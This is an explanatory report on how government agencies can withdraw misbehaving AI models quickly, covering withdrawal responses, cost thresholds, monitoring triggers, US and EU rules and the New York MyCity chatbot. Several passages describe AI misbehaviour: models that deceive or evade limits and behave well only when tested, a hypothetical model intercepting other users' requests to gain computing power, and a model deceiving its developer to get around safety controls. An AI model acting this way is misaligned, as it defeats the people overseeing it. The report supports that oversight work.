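# Designing government AI deployments so that a misbehaving model can be withdrawn quickly

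## What it means to withdraw a model from a public service

Withdrawing a model means taking it out of service in some or all of its uses, temporarily or permanently. Government agencies use AI models to sort applications, look up rules, draft letters and summarise case files, and they rent most of these models from private companies. Any of the models may prove unsafe, be compromised by an attacker or become unavailable when a contract ends. People will still be applying for benefits, permits and medical care, so an agency that wants to withdraw a model quickly without stopping the service has to make most of the arrangements beforehand.

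A deployment is a model together with the prompts, data connections, software and staff procedures through which an agency uses it. For example, a benefits office might use a model on a company's servers to sort new unemployment claims into three queues: pay, ask for more information, or investigate for fraud. With every claim the office sends a prompt, a page of standing instructions on matters such as which reasons for leaving a job still entitle a person to benefits. Search software adds the relevant passages of state law to the request. For incomplete claims the office runs an agent, a model with permission to act in other computer systems, which writes to employers and updates the case record. A contractor's letter-writing tool relies on the same model, though the office's technicians may not know it. The clerks have stopped reading the claims in the "pay" queue very closely.

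Real offices have similar components. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes a tool that connects Anthropic's model Claude to federal regulations and state manuals, so that caseworkers for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, can ask policy questions and get answers with sources. Caseworkers still decide eligibility. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes an agent that helps caseworkers in California with benefit applications and gets the search for missing records started early.

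After a model is removed, the agent's passwords still work, the prompts still suit the old model, and the clerks may be out of practice. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) warned that chatbots and automated eligibility tools can devalue public workers' skills and lower the quality of their decisions. Staff also keep some of their knowledge in places that system diagrams don't show. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) observed unemployment adjudicators at work in Colorado and found that many kept private banks of questions for claimants, for instance in Excel. Such a spreadsheet is an unofficial backup for a model that drafts questions, but only while its owner keeps it up to date.

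*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly, and to "safely discontinue use" of any that does not meet the minimum safeguards. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions on federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact, and human review of the output does not by itself exempt it. The memorandum sets no time limit for discontinuing use and does not cover national security systems.

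### Where the model runs

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on its vendor's servers and the office sends each claim there. The office controls its own prompts, documents and user accounts, and it can stop sending requests. The vendor holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and decides when to update or discontinue a version. Some vendors offer version pinning, which keeps a deployment on one exact version until the customer chooses to change it. Federal agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026 through a hosted product that had passed FedRAMP, the US government's security review for cloud services, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced free licences and half-price usage for state, local and tribal governments as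 well, many of which have few technical staff.

A government cloud is a set of data centres that a commercial provider keeps separate for public-sector customers under stricter security rules. The provider runs the machines, while the agency can usually set network access, keep its own logs and choose among the available model versions. The model itself may run outside the government cloud. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* describes an arrangement in which customers inside the government cloud reached OpenAI's models over a private link to Microsoft's commercial network. An agency with that set-up would have to consider both clouds when withdrawing a model. Microsoft (2025) announced that, by April 2025, the same service had approval for data at every US classification level.

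For classified work, the model runs on an air-gapped network, which has no physical connection to the public internet. Defense One (2024) described an early case in which users could query the model but not train it on new data, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) extended the arrangement to a much stronger model. The agency and its cloud operator control access and updates. Isolation also keeps the vendor out. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it could neither observe nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

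If the developer has published the model's weights, the agency can also download them and run the model itself. Magesh and colleagues did this in Colorado's trial because claim records could not leave the state's secure computing environment. They trained open-weight models further on past claims and ran them inside that environment. One component suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift, and another drafted questions for the claimant or employer. An agency with its own copy can freeze, alter or delete it, and no vendor can take it away. But the agency also has to notice faults, repair them and keep track of every copy without a vendor's help.

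### Four reasons to withdraw

Ordinary error is the most familiar kind of misbehavior. In 2013 Michigan deployed a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. The cause was error, not an attack or deception by the model. An agency can measure such errors by checking a sample of cases, confine the model to cases it handles well, or go back to an earlier version if an update caused the trouble. It must also find and reopen the bad decisions, and a faster system produces more of them. Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that credited its AI system with clearing a large claims backlog in a single month. An undetected error in a system that fast would affect many people before the first appeal came in.

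Training can also leave a model with harmful behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive its users or evade limits on what it may do. Sampling is weaker evidence here, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. Earlier versions may have the same tendency, so reverting to the previous version may not help. A model from another developer, or no model at all, is the safer choice. Agencies will often have to act before anyone knows the cause. Kelley noted that GPT-5.6 became available for government work weeks after one of the models took part in an autonomous digital attack. An agency reading such news would want to know whether training or someone's instructions caused the behaviour.

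A model is compromised when someone has tampered with its weights, training data, instructions or hosting. The agency then has to change passwords, save the logs before they disappear, and treat everything the model could reach as suspect. A copy that predates the tampering may still be sound. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn who it is, but at a benefits office that delay would harm claimants.

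When an agency loses its vendor, the model itself may still work as well as ever. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that three federal AI deals were due to expire at the end of September 2026, including OpenAI's before it was renewed through 2028. Disputes can also end a contract. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million agreement with Anthropic after a disagreement over permitted uses (Newsday, 2026), as part of the wider removal of Claude from US agencies that year. The agency can safely run the model until the last permitted day, and should use that time to prepare a replacement. An earlier version from the same vendor under the same contract would not solve the problem.

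The reason a service is misbehaving is often unclear at first. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report on incident response for AI developers, describes a hypothetical case in which a model's customers start to receive answers unrelated to their questions. The security team concludes that an outsider has hacked the service, but later tests show that the model itself was intercepting other users' requests to gain computing power. If the team had acted only on its first diagnosis, it might have closed the supposed security hole and returned the same model to service.

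### Six responses

Agencies and vendors use words such as "shutdown" and "rollback" loosely. At the benefits office the differences are concrete.

| Response | What the office does | What sorts the claims meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Stops the model from sending claims to the fraud queue, but keeps it for the other queues | The same model, with clerks judging possible fraud |
| Suspension | Stops all requests to the model during an investigation | Nothing, until one of the next three responses begins |
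| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version of the same model or deployment, such as last month's prompt | The earlier version |
| Substitution | Connects a different model in place of the withdrawn one | The different model |
| Fallback | Continues without a general-purpose AI model | Clerks, fixed rules or an older computer system |
| Permanent retirement | Ends the model's use for good and removes its access rights | Whatever has replaced it |

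Restriction, suspension and retirement differ in how much of the model's work stops and for how long. Whichever applies, the office can use rollback, substitution or fallback to get that work done afterwards. If it suspends the model without choosing one of the last three, claims pile up unprocessed.

The Colorado trial gives some reason to check whether falling back to work without AI would make a service slower or worse. Adjudicators rated the AI system highly, but in a randomised comparison on historical cases, it improved neither quality nor speed over adjudicators who worked without it. The trial covered one task in a test environment, with staff who still knew how to do the job unaided.

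### A framework written for developers

O'Brien and colleagues wrote one of the early attempts to plan for all this. Their concern was catastrophic risk from the most capable models, and their starting point was that testing before release will miss some dangers. They proposed that developers prepare a set of "deployment corrections", in five groups:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or keeping access only for an approved list;
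- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far the model can act on its own;
- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connections to other software;
- shutdown, which runs from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these corrections and set some to trigger automatically. The process for using them has four stages, adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. In preparation, the developer identifies what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who has authority, and agrees fallbacks with customers whose own services are critical. Monitoring and analysis separates real incidents from false alarms. Execution covers containing the harm, repairing the cause and moving critical customers to their fallbacks. Recovery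 and follow-up includes testing the model before it returns, notifying customers, and reviewing why nobody foresaw the problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), also aimed at developers, later included the corrections as one layer in a wider defence.

The framework is a proposal, illustrated by three invented scenarios, and it assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Real shutdowns offered little guidance. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that hardly anyone had come to depend on either. They expected companies to become more reluctant to withdraw a model once many other services relied on it, as a benefits office would.

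An agency that buys access to a hosted model can block its own users, slow its own requests, filter the model's output, disconnect the agent or stop using the model. It cannot take many of the measures available to the vendor, such as retraining the model or switching off the data centre. An agency that runs downloaded weights, as Colorado did, is closer to the developer's position. The vendor can compare traffic from thousands of customers, while the agency sees only its own. But the agency has information that the vendor does not, such as successful appeals and complaints from claimants.

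Government buyers are also affected when a developer corrects a problem with its model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write into their contracts a right to restrict or withdraw a model, with exceptions to any promise of continuous service. Such clauses make it easier for a vendor to withdraw a dangerous model, but a benefits office can then lose its model overnight without any breach of contract. Being on the approved list for continued access also has a drawback. In the scenario of the model that intercepts requests, an automatic limit cuts off most customers early on, but essential customers keep their access and continue to receive unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. An agency with privileged access therefore needs its own way to stop using the model.

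When a company pulls a product, its customers may go to a competitor, but people who need unemployment benefits have no other office to go to. A government agency that withdraws a model therefore has to plan for new claims as well as those the model has already sorted wrongly.

### How long withdrawal takes

Two measures capture the speed of a withdrawal. Exposure time runs from the start of a fault until the model can no longer act. Outage time runs from disabling the model until an acceptable service is running again. When the steps follow one another:

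exposure time = time to detect + time to decide + time to disable

outage time = time to restore

Suppose an overnight update makes the benefits office's model send honest claims to the fraud queue. Staff notice after 6 hours. Managers, lawyers and the vendor then take 30 hours to agree to withdraw the model. Technicians need 2 hours to disable it and 20 more to get an earlier version running. Exposure lasts 38 hours (6 + 30 + 2), and the outage lasts 20. If the office receives 50 claims an hour around the clock, the faulty model has sorted 1,900 claims, and another 1,000 have arrived during the outage and are waiting to be sorted.

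| Change | Exposure (hours) | Outage (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 20 |
| Detection takes 3 hours instead of 6 | 35 | 20 |
| Decision takes 15 hours instead of 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Disabling takes 1 hour instead of 2 | 37 | 20 |
| Restoration takes 10 hours instead of 20 | 38 | 10 |

The decision is the step worth shortening. An instant off switch would still leave 36 hours of exposure, while a decision in 2 hours would cut the total to 10 hours and the number of wrongly handled claims to at most 500. Each step's share of the total depends on the fault. If an error comes to light only through appeals, detection could take weeks, far longer than the other steps.

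One way to decide faster is to settle in advance who may act alone. In the scenario of the intercepted requests, the trouble starts after one in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep. By five, the head of the security team has enough evidence to order an emergency shutdown, which the written plan allows. Another way is to suspend first and deliberate afterwards. If the benefits office disables its model as soon as staff notice the fault, exposure falls to 8 hours. The outage stays at 20 hours only if technicians start on the replacement at once. If they wait until the managers finish their discussion, 30 hours after staff noticed the fault, the office has no working service for 48 hours.

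The 20-hour figure also depends on the office having something ready to restore. A US agency may not use a system until it has a formal security approval, called an authorization to operate. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work in August 2026 only after months of security testing. Replaceability, meaning how little time and work it takes to remove a model and run the service another way, therefore depends heavily on whether a substitute is approved before the agency needs it.

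## When the evidence is strong enough to withdraw a model

The benefits office took 30 hours to decide on a withdrawal and only 2 to carry it out. Such decisions take too long when nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. Proving that a model is unsafe can take weeks, and a faulty model keeps doing harm in the meantime. The office therefore needs to know how likely a fault must be before it suspends the model and investigates. It can estimate this threshold roughly by comparing the expected harm from waiting with the expected harm from stopping.

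### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, given the evidence so far. Let h be the expected harm per day if the model is unsafe and keeps running. Let c be the daily expense and harm of running the service without the model, including overtime, late payments and mistakes by whatever replaces it.

Leaving the model on for a day has an expected cost of p × h, because the harm occurs only if the model really is unsafe. Suspending it costs c whether or not the suspicion turns out to be right. The office should suspend during the investigation when

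p × h > c

Dividing both sides by h gives the threshold probability:

p* = c / h

The length of the investigation drops out as long as h and c stay constant, since a longer investigation multiplies both sides equally.

Suppose an unsafe model would do $2 million of harm a day, and working without it costs $150,000 a day. The office should suspend the model when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 150,000 / 2,000,000, or 7.5%. It should therefore suspend at 8%, even though the model is 92% likely to be sound. A tested substitute that cuts the cost of working without the model to $20,000 a day lowers the threshold to 1%.

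Suppose the agency estimates from early complaints that p is 5%. Leaving the model on then has an expected cost of $100,000 a day. That is less than the $150,000 a day it would cost to suspend the model without a substitute. If the agency has a substitute, suspension costs $20,000 a day, which is $80,000 less than leaving the model on. An agency that prepares a substitute can therefore suspend a model on weaker evidence.

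The same arithmetic applies to partial withdrawal. If $1.8 million of the daily harm would come from the fraud queue, and clerks could take over that queue for $30,000 a day, the threshold for restricting the model is about 1.7%. The office could take the model off the fraud queue at the first credible complaint and keep using it on the other queues until the evidence against it grew stronger.

The office should count in h only the harm that suspension would prevent, so it should subtract the wrongful rejections that clerks would make anyway. The value of c tends to rise during a long outage, because a claimant who can wait three days for a payment may not be able to wait three weeks. Managers also see c in their own budgets, while most of h falls on claimants and may take months to discover. In Michigan, for example, the people whom the fraud system falsely accused faced the fines. An agency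 that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

Estimating p is harder. Suppose a serious fault is present in 1% of weeks. A weekly check of sampled cases detects 80% of these faults, but raises an alarm in 5% of the weeks when nothing is wrong. Over 10,000 weeks, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. After an alarm, p is 80 / 575, or about 14%. Although most alarms are false, each one justifies suspending the model if the threshold is 7.5%.

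### Catastrophes, unpriced harm and false alarms

The rule becomes unstable when the main danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model with the same ordinary costs also has access to a regional power grid's control software, and an unsafe version could cause a $50 billion disaster.

| Daily chance of disaster if the model is unsafe | Expected daily harm (h) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | 7.5% |
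| 1 in 100,000 | $2.5 million | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $7 million | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $52 million | 0.3% |

Nobody can observe whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but the threshold differs by a factor of 20 between the two. An agency has some reason to lean towards suspension, because it can reverse a suspension but not a disaster. If taken too far, this argument would rule out running any model, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe. Suspending a model can also cost lives, for instance if it helps to dispatch ambulances. A more robust approach is to reduce the model's access until it can no longer cause the disaster, and to agree in advance that certain findings, such as evidence of tampering with the weights, lead to suspension without any calculation.

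Some harms, such as a false accusation of fraud or a wrongful detention, can't sensibly be priced. The office can sometimes compare harms of the same kind instead. If a faulty model would leave 200 people a day without benefits, and the backlog from a suspension would leave 10, the threshold for suspension is a 5% chance that the model is faulty. This doesn't work when stopping and continuing cause different kinds of harm. Legislators often deal with such cases by setting a fixed duty to stop the model, whatever the consequences.

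The weekly check above would produce two or three false alarms a year. If each led to a three-day suspension, the yearly cost would be about $1.2 million without a substitute and $150,000 with one. The expected-cost rule already accounts for these losses, but it doesn't account for staff starting to ignore the alarm after repeated false ones. A less sensitive alarm would cause fewer interruptions but miss more real faults.

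A quick second check is usually better. Suppose it is as accurate as the weekly check and independent of it. A second alarm would then raise p from 14% to about 72%, while no alarm would lower it to about 3%. At 3%, an office without a substitute should return the model to service, but one with a 1% threshold should stay on its substitute and keep looking. If both checks rely on the same sample or the same flawed test, they aren't independent, and the second adds much less.

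### What can trigger a suspension

A trigger is a finding that an agency has agreed in advance to act on, with a named person responsible for acting. With a trigger in place, managers don't have to argue about p, h and c during an emergency.

Monitoring can provide a numerical trigger, but the agency first has to know the normal error rate. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), an audit by the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General, cites research on AI-written clinical notes in which the tool invented content at a rate of 1.5%. Of those inventions, 44% might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, which gives a serious-error rate of about 0.7%. A hospital that suspended its tool after any serious error would rarely be able to use it, so the trigger should be a clear rise above the baseline. A sample of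 100 items is too small, because it would contain fewer than one serious error on average.

Complaints and successful appeals reveal errors that an agency didn't think to test for, but they help only if staff can connect them to the model. At the VA, clinicians were using two general-purpose chat tools to draft notes and summarise care, but the department couldn't identify the resulting records afterwards. The VA Office of Inspector General searched a patient safety system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. The head of AI at the department's patient safety centre explained that a manager might file an incident under the patient's outcome without identifying the tool's role. An empty search result from such a system provides almost no information about p, because the search would probably have found nothing even if the tools had been causing harm.

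Researchers, journalists and security agencies may find faults before the agency does. The agency should rerun their tests on its own deployment where it can, because its prompts and documents may make the fault better or worse. Rerunning a list of questions with known answers may take only an hour. If outsiders found that the model behaves differently when tested, a pass would barely lower p, and the agency should give more weight to evidence from real use.

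A notice from a vendor can raise p sharply before the agency has seen any errors. But the vendor may have commercial reasons to delay the notice until it is certain. An agency can reasonably treat missing information as a trigger too, for example if its monitoring fails or the vendor stops answering questions about an incident.

### Incident reports under state law

Two US states have set deadlines for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

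These deadlines are long given how quickly harm could build up in an agency's deployment. At $2 million a day, an unsafe model could do $6 million of harm in 72 hours and $30 million in 15 days. Any harm done before the developer noticed the incident would add to these totals.

The reports may also never reach the agencies that use the model. Both laws require developers to send them to state officials, but neither requires developers to tell their customers. California's emergency office may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. Many faults also fall outside the reporting duty. SB 53 covers events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It wouldn't cover a model that sent thousands of honest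 claims to a fraud queue. An agency that wants prompt notice of ordinary faults has to require it in its contract.

### What the rules require of agencies

The main US rule is the budget office memorandum by Vought, known as M-25-21. It gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- testing before deployment, if necessary by querying a vendor's model and observing the output;
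- an impact assessment, which an official must sign to accept the risk;
- ongoing monitoring, designed to detect changes in the system or its use;
- training for the people who operate it;
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment must cover the effects of both using and not using AI, so it is a natural place to record estimates of h and c. The required plan to discontinue a model that performs badly isn't one of the seven practices, so an agency can document all seven without showing that it could withdraw a model. The memorandum also lets each agency decide what counts as performing badly.

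An agency must stop using non-compliant AI, but it can keep the rest of the computer system. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, by Friedler and Selbst (2025), traces this rule to a 2024 Biden administration memorandum. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum but kept the rule. The rule can leave a well-documented model in use after it becomes dangerous, and it can force an agency to withdraw a harmless model that lacks documentation.

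Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The second ground for a waiver rewards poor preparation, because an agency with no substitute and no fallback can truthfully argue that losing its model would be unacceptable.

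The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends in item MANAGE 2.4 having mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and making sure the people responsible understand their role. MANAGE 2.4 comes closer to describing a working withdrawal plan than the seven minimum practices do, but it gives no threshold for using one.

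European law sets a firmer duty. Under the EU AI Act's rules in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, must suspend the system if they have reason to consider that using it according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Deployers have to keep the system's logs for at least six months where they control them, and give the people overseeing the system the necessary training and authority.

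"Reason to consider" is a low threshold, and the article doesn't account for c. A European benefits office with no other way of handling claims would have to suspend its model just as promptly as one with a tested substitute. The article doesn't require deployers to prepare a substitute or a fallback, so the office could comply and still leave claimants waiting.

The duty doesn't apply yet, as the European Union amended the Act in 2026 to set later dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that started using a model in 2025 and has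 not significantly changed its design could therefore wait until August 2030.

### Whether agencies comply

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how US agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. Some had stopped using AI that didn't comply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any such use, and the State Department had retired a pilot. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and either retired four others or returned them to a pre-deployment stage.

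The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use hadn't met all the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor published an update. FedScoop identified only one waiver in use.

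These answers show that agencies can stop using AI when a deadline forces them to. But they had a year's notice, and FedScoop didn't report how long each withdrawal took or what happened to the service afterwards. It is unknown whether the same agencies could suspend a model overnight.

An AI tool's classification can affect which safeguards an agency applies to it. The VA treated a dedicated note-taking tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact and applied the minimum practices to it. It didn't classify its general-purpose chat tools that way, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because the tools write new text that can end up in a medical record. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and most of those were for drafting notes, a task similar to Ambient AI Scribe's. The department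 agreed, in one case only in principle, to the inspector general's recommendations on permitted uses, safeguards and incident reporting, with a target date of April 2027. Until it makes those changes, a dangerous fault in the chat tools could go unnoticed for a long time.

Agencies also differ in their capacity to comply. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) compared agency compliance plans and found that Homeland Security had a detailed waiver procedure, while the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still developing one. Langevin expects under-resourced agencies to struggle even with the basics. FedScoop likewise found that agencies' 2025 plans varied in how thoroughly they identified high-impact AI.

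An agency that doesn't know where it uses AI, or who decides about it, will be slow to act on any trigger for withdrawing a model. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Yet GAO found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses only in March 2026, and that the agency's officials couldn't establish why earlier ones had never appeared. The Defense Department reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October, recommended that the department define roles and responsibilities in the forum where its officials resolve problems with responsible AI.

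### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that it gave illegal advice. It told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. It also got the minimum wage wrong.

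The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the chatbot was still online on 2 April 2024. Then-mayor Eric Adams defended it and promised to fix the problems. The city added warnings against treating the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice, improved some of the answers, and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer. It stayed online for another 22 months.

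By April 2024 the probability p that the chatbot was misbehaving was close to 1, because anyone could put the same questions to it and get illegal advice. The decision therefore depended on whether the harm h from leaving it up was greater than the cost c of taking it down. The city doesn't appear to have published an estimate of either, but c was probably small, since business owners could look up the rules on the city's website. Suppose the extra time would have cost them $500 a day in total. A single restaurant that took $20 a day from the tips of each of 25 workers on the chatbot's advice would have done as much harm.

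City staff could have put the public's questions to a private version of the chatbot. This weakens the best argument for keeping it online, which is that real questions helped the city find and fix errors. Narrowing the range of questions was a form of restriction and may well have reduced the harm. The warnings were a weaker remedy, because people used the chatbot to find out what the law required.

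At a panel, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, mentioned an airline chatbot whose wrong answer had led to a lawsuit, and said, "That can't happen to government." Rakesh Malhotra, whose company helped to build the tool, said at the same event that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" In Malhotra's account, the team treated concerns as something to work through, not a reason to slow down. That attitude helps to get a service launched, but someone also needs to be responsible for deciding when to stop it.

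The city eventually withdrew the chatbot to save money. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the cut. By 4 February the chatbot was offline, and its page carried a notice that the "beta test" had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website. The journalists' findings did lead to the withdrawal, but only after an election and a budget shortfall.

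The city has since tried to link complaints more directly to corrections. A law passed in 2025 requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess city agencies' algorithmic tools and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed.

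## Who can switch a model off

Switching off a model takes both the legal authority to order it, under a statute, a contract or an internal delegation, and the technical ability to do it, through passwords, network controls or control of the machines. New York City had both for its MyCity chatbot, since the mayor had the authority to end it and the city controlled the web page that offered it. Agencies often have only one. A vendor that runs the servers can stop a model but has no right to if it has promised continuous service. An official with the authority to stop a model can't do so at night if only a contractor's staff have the passwords and they can't be reached.

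### Ability and authority in each arrangement

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who may order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | The vendor, for all customers at once; the agency, for its own requests | The agency for its own use; the vendor as far as its contract allows |
| Government cloud | The cloud host and the agency; the vendor only if the host gives it access | The agency; the host and the vendor under their own contracts |
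| Isolated classified network | The agency and its cloud operator | The agency or military command; the vendor may end a licence but can't enforce that technically |
| Weights the agency has downloaded | Whoever runs each copy | The agency |
| An integrator's product | The integrator, and whoever hosts the model behind it | The agency, through its contract with the integrator |
| A shared government platform | The central agency that runs it | The central agency for the platform; each agency for its own staff |

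An integrator is a company that builds someone else's model into a larger product, like the contractor behind the benefits office's letter-writing tool. The office can block its own connection to the model in minutes, but the tool will keep producing letters until the contractor acts.

Vendors of hosted models can also change how a model responds to an agency without switching it off. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

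According to the same order, however, Anthropic can't observe or shut down Claude Gov, the version for national security users, after handing it over. A monitoring tool scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare was therefore only a contract term. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use.

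Central government can have the technical means to switch off a model across agencies without having the legal authority to do so. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a shared AI platform called USAi, told agencies the same day that it was suspending all Anthropic models there. Six months later the court held that the termination orders of GSA and seven other civilian agencies lacked legal authorization. The agencies remained free to drop Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

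### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed a memorandum on vendor control of military and intelligence systems on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Section 2(c) of the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI systems that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

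The wording leaves some doubt about whether the government can approve a vendor's shutdown or only a modification. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies the prior-approval condition to disabling and degrading a model as well. The Next Web likewise concluded, in *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, that a company could no longer pull a deployed model from military use on its own.

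If a model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can switch it off even when a contract takes away its right to do so. An agency that took the word "capability" literally would therefore have to run the model on machines the vendor cannot control. However, the reference to contractual clauses suggests that a promise from the vendor may be enough.

The memorandum blames earlier administrations for dangerous dependence on single vendors. It orders agencies to revise procurement so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The responsible officials must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by supplying its model through an integrator.

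Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to one year where national security requires the relationship. Permitted grounds include operational need, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

These rules don't protect a benefits office, because they apply only to agencies that use national security systems or otherwise serve a national security role. They also leave gaps for the agencies they do cover. The memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, but it doesn't specify who may act or set a time limit. It defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the term anywhere else. The public text also doesn't require vendors to report faults.

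Follow-up policies could fill these gaps. Three were due within 90 days, by 3 September:

- an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems;
- a classified annex.

The revised procurement processes, a joint strategy for AI risk management and standard testing methods were due within 120 days, by 3 October. It is unclear how much of this work agencies finished on time, and some of it may be secret. The governance policy was partly the responsibility of the Committee on National Security Systems, which Trump re-established in June, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. In October the Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI, but Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, linked it to separate presidential directives on "truth-seeking"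 and "ideological neutrality".

### Should the developer keep a switch?

The case for leaving control with the developer has three premises:

1. The developer usually learns of a fault first, because it trained the model and can compare problems across all its customers.
2. A fault in a shared model affects every customer, and the developer can stop all the hosted copies in one step.
3. Customers who depend on a model are slow to give it up.

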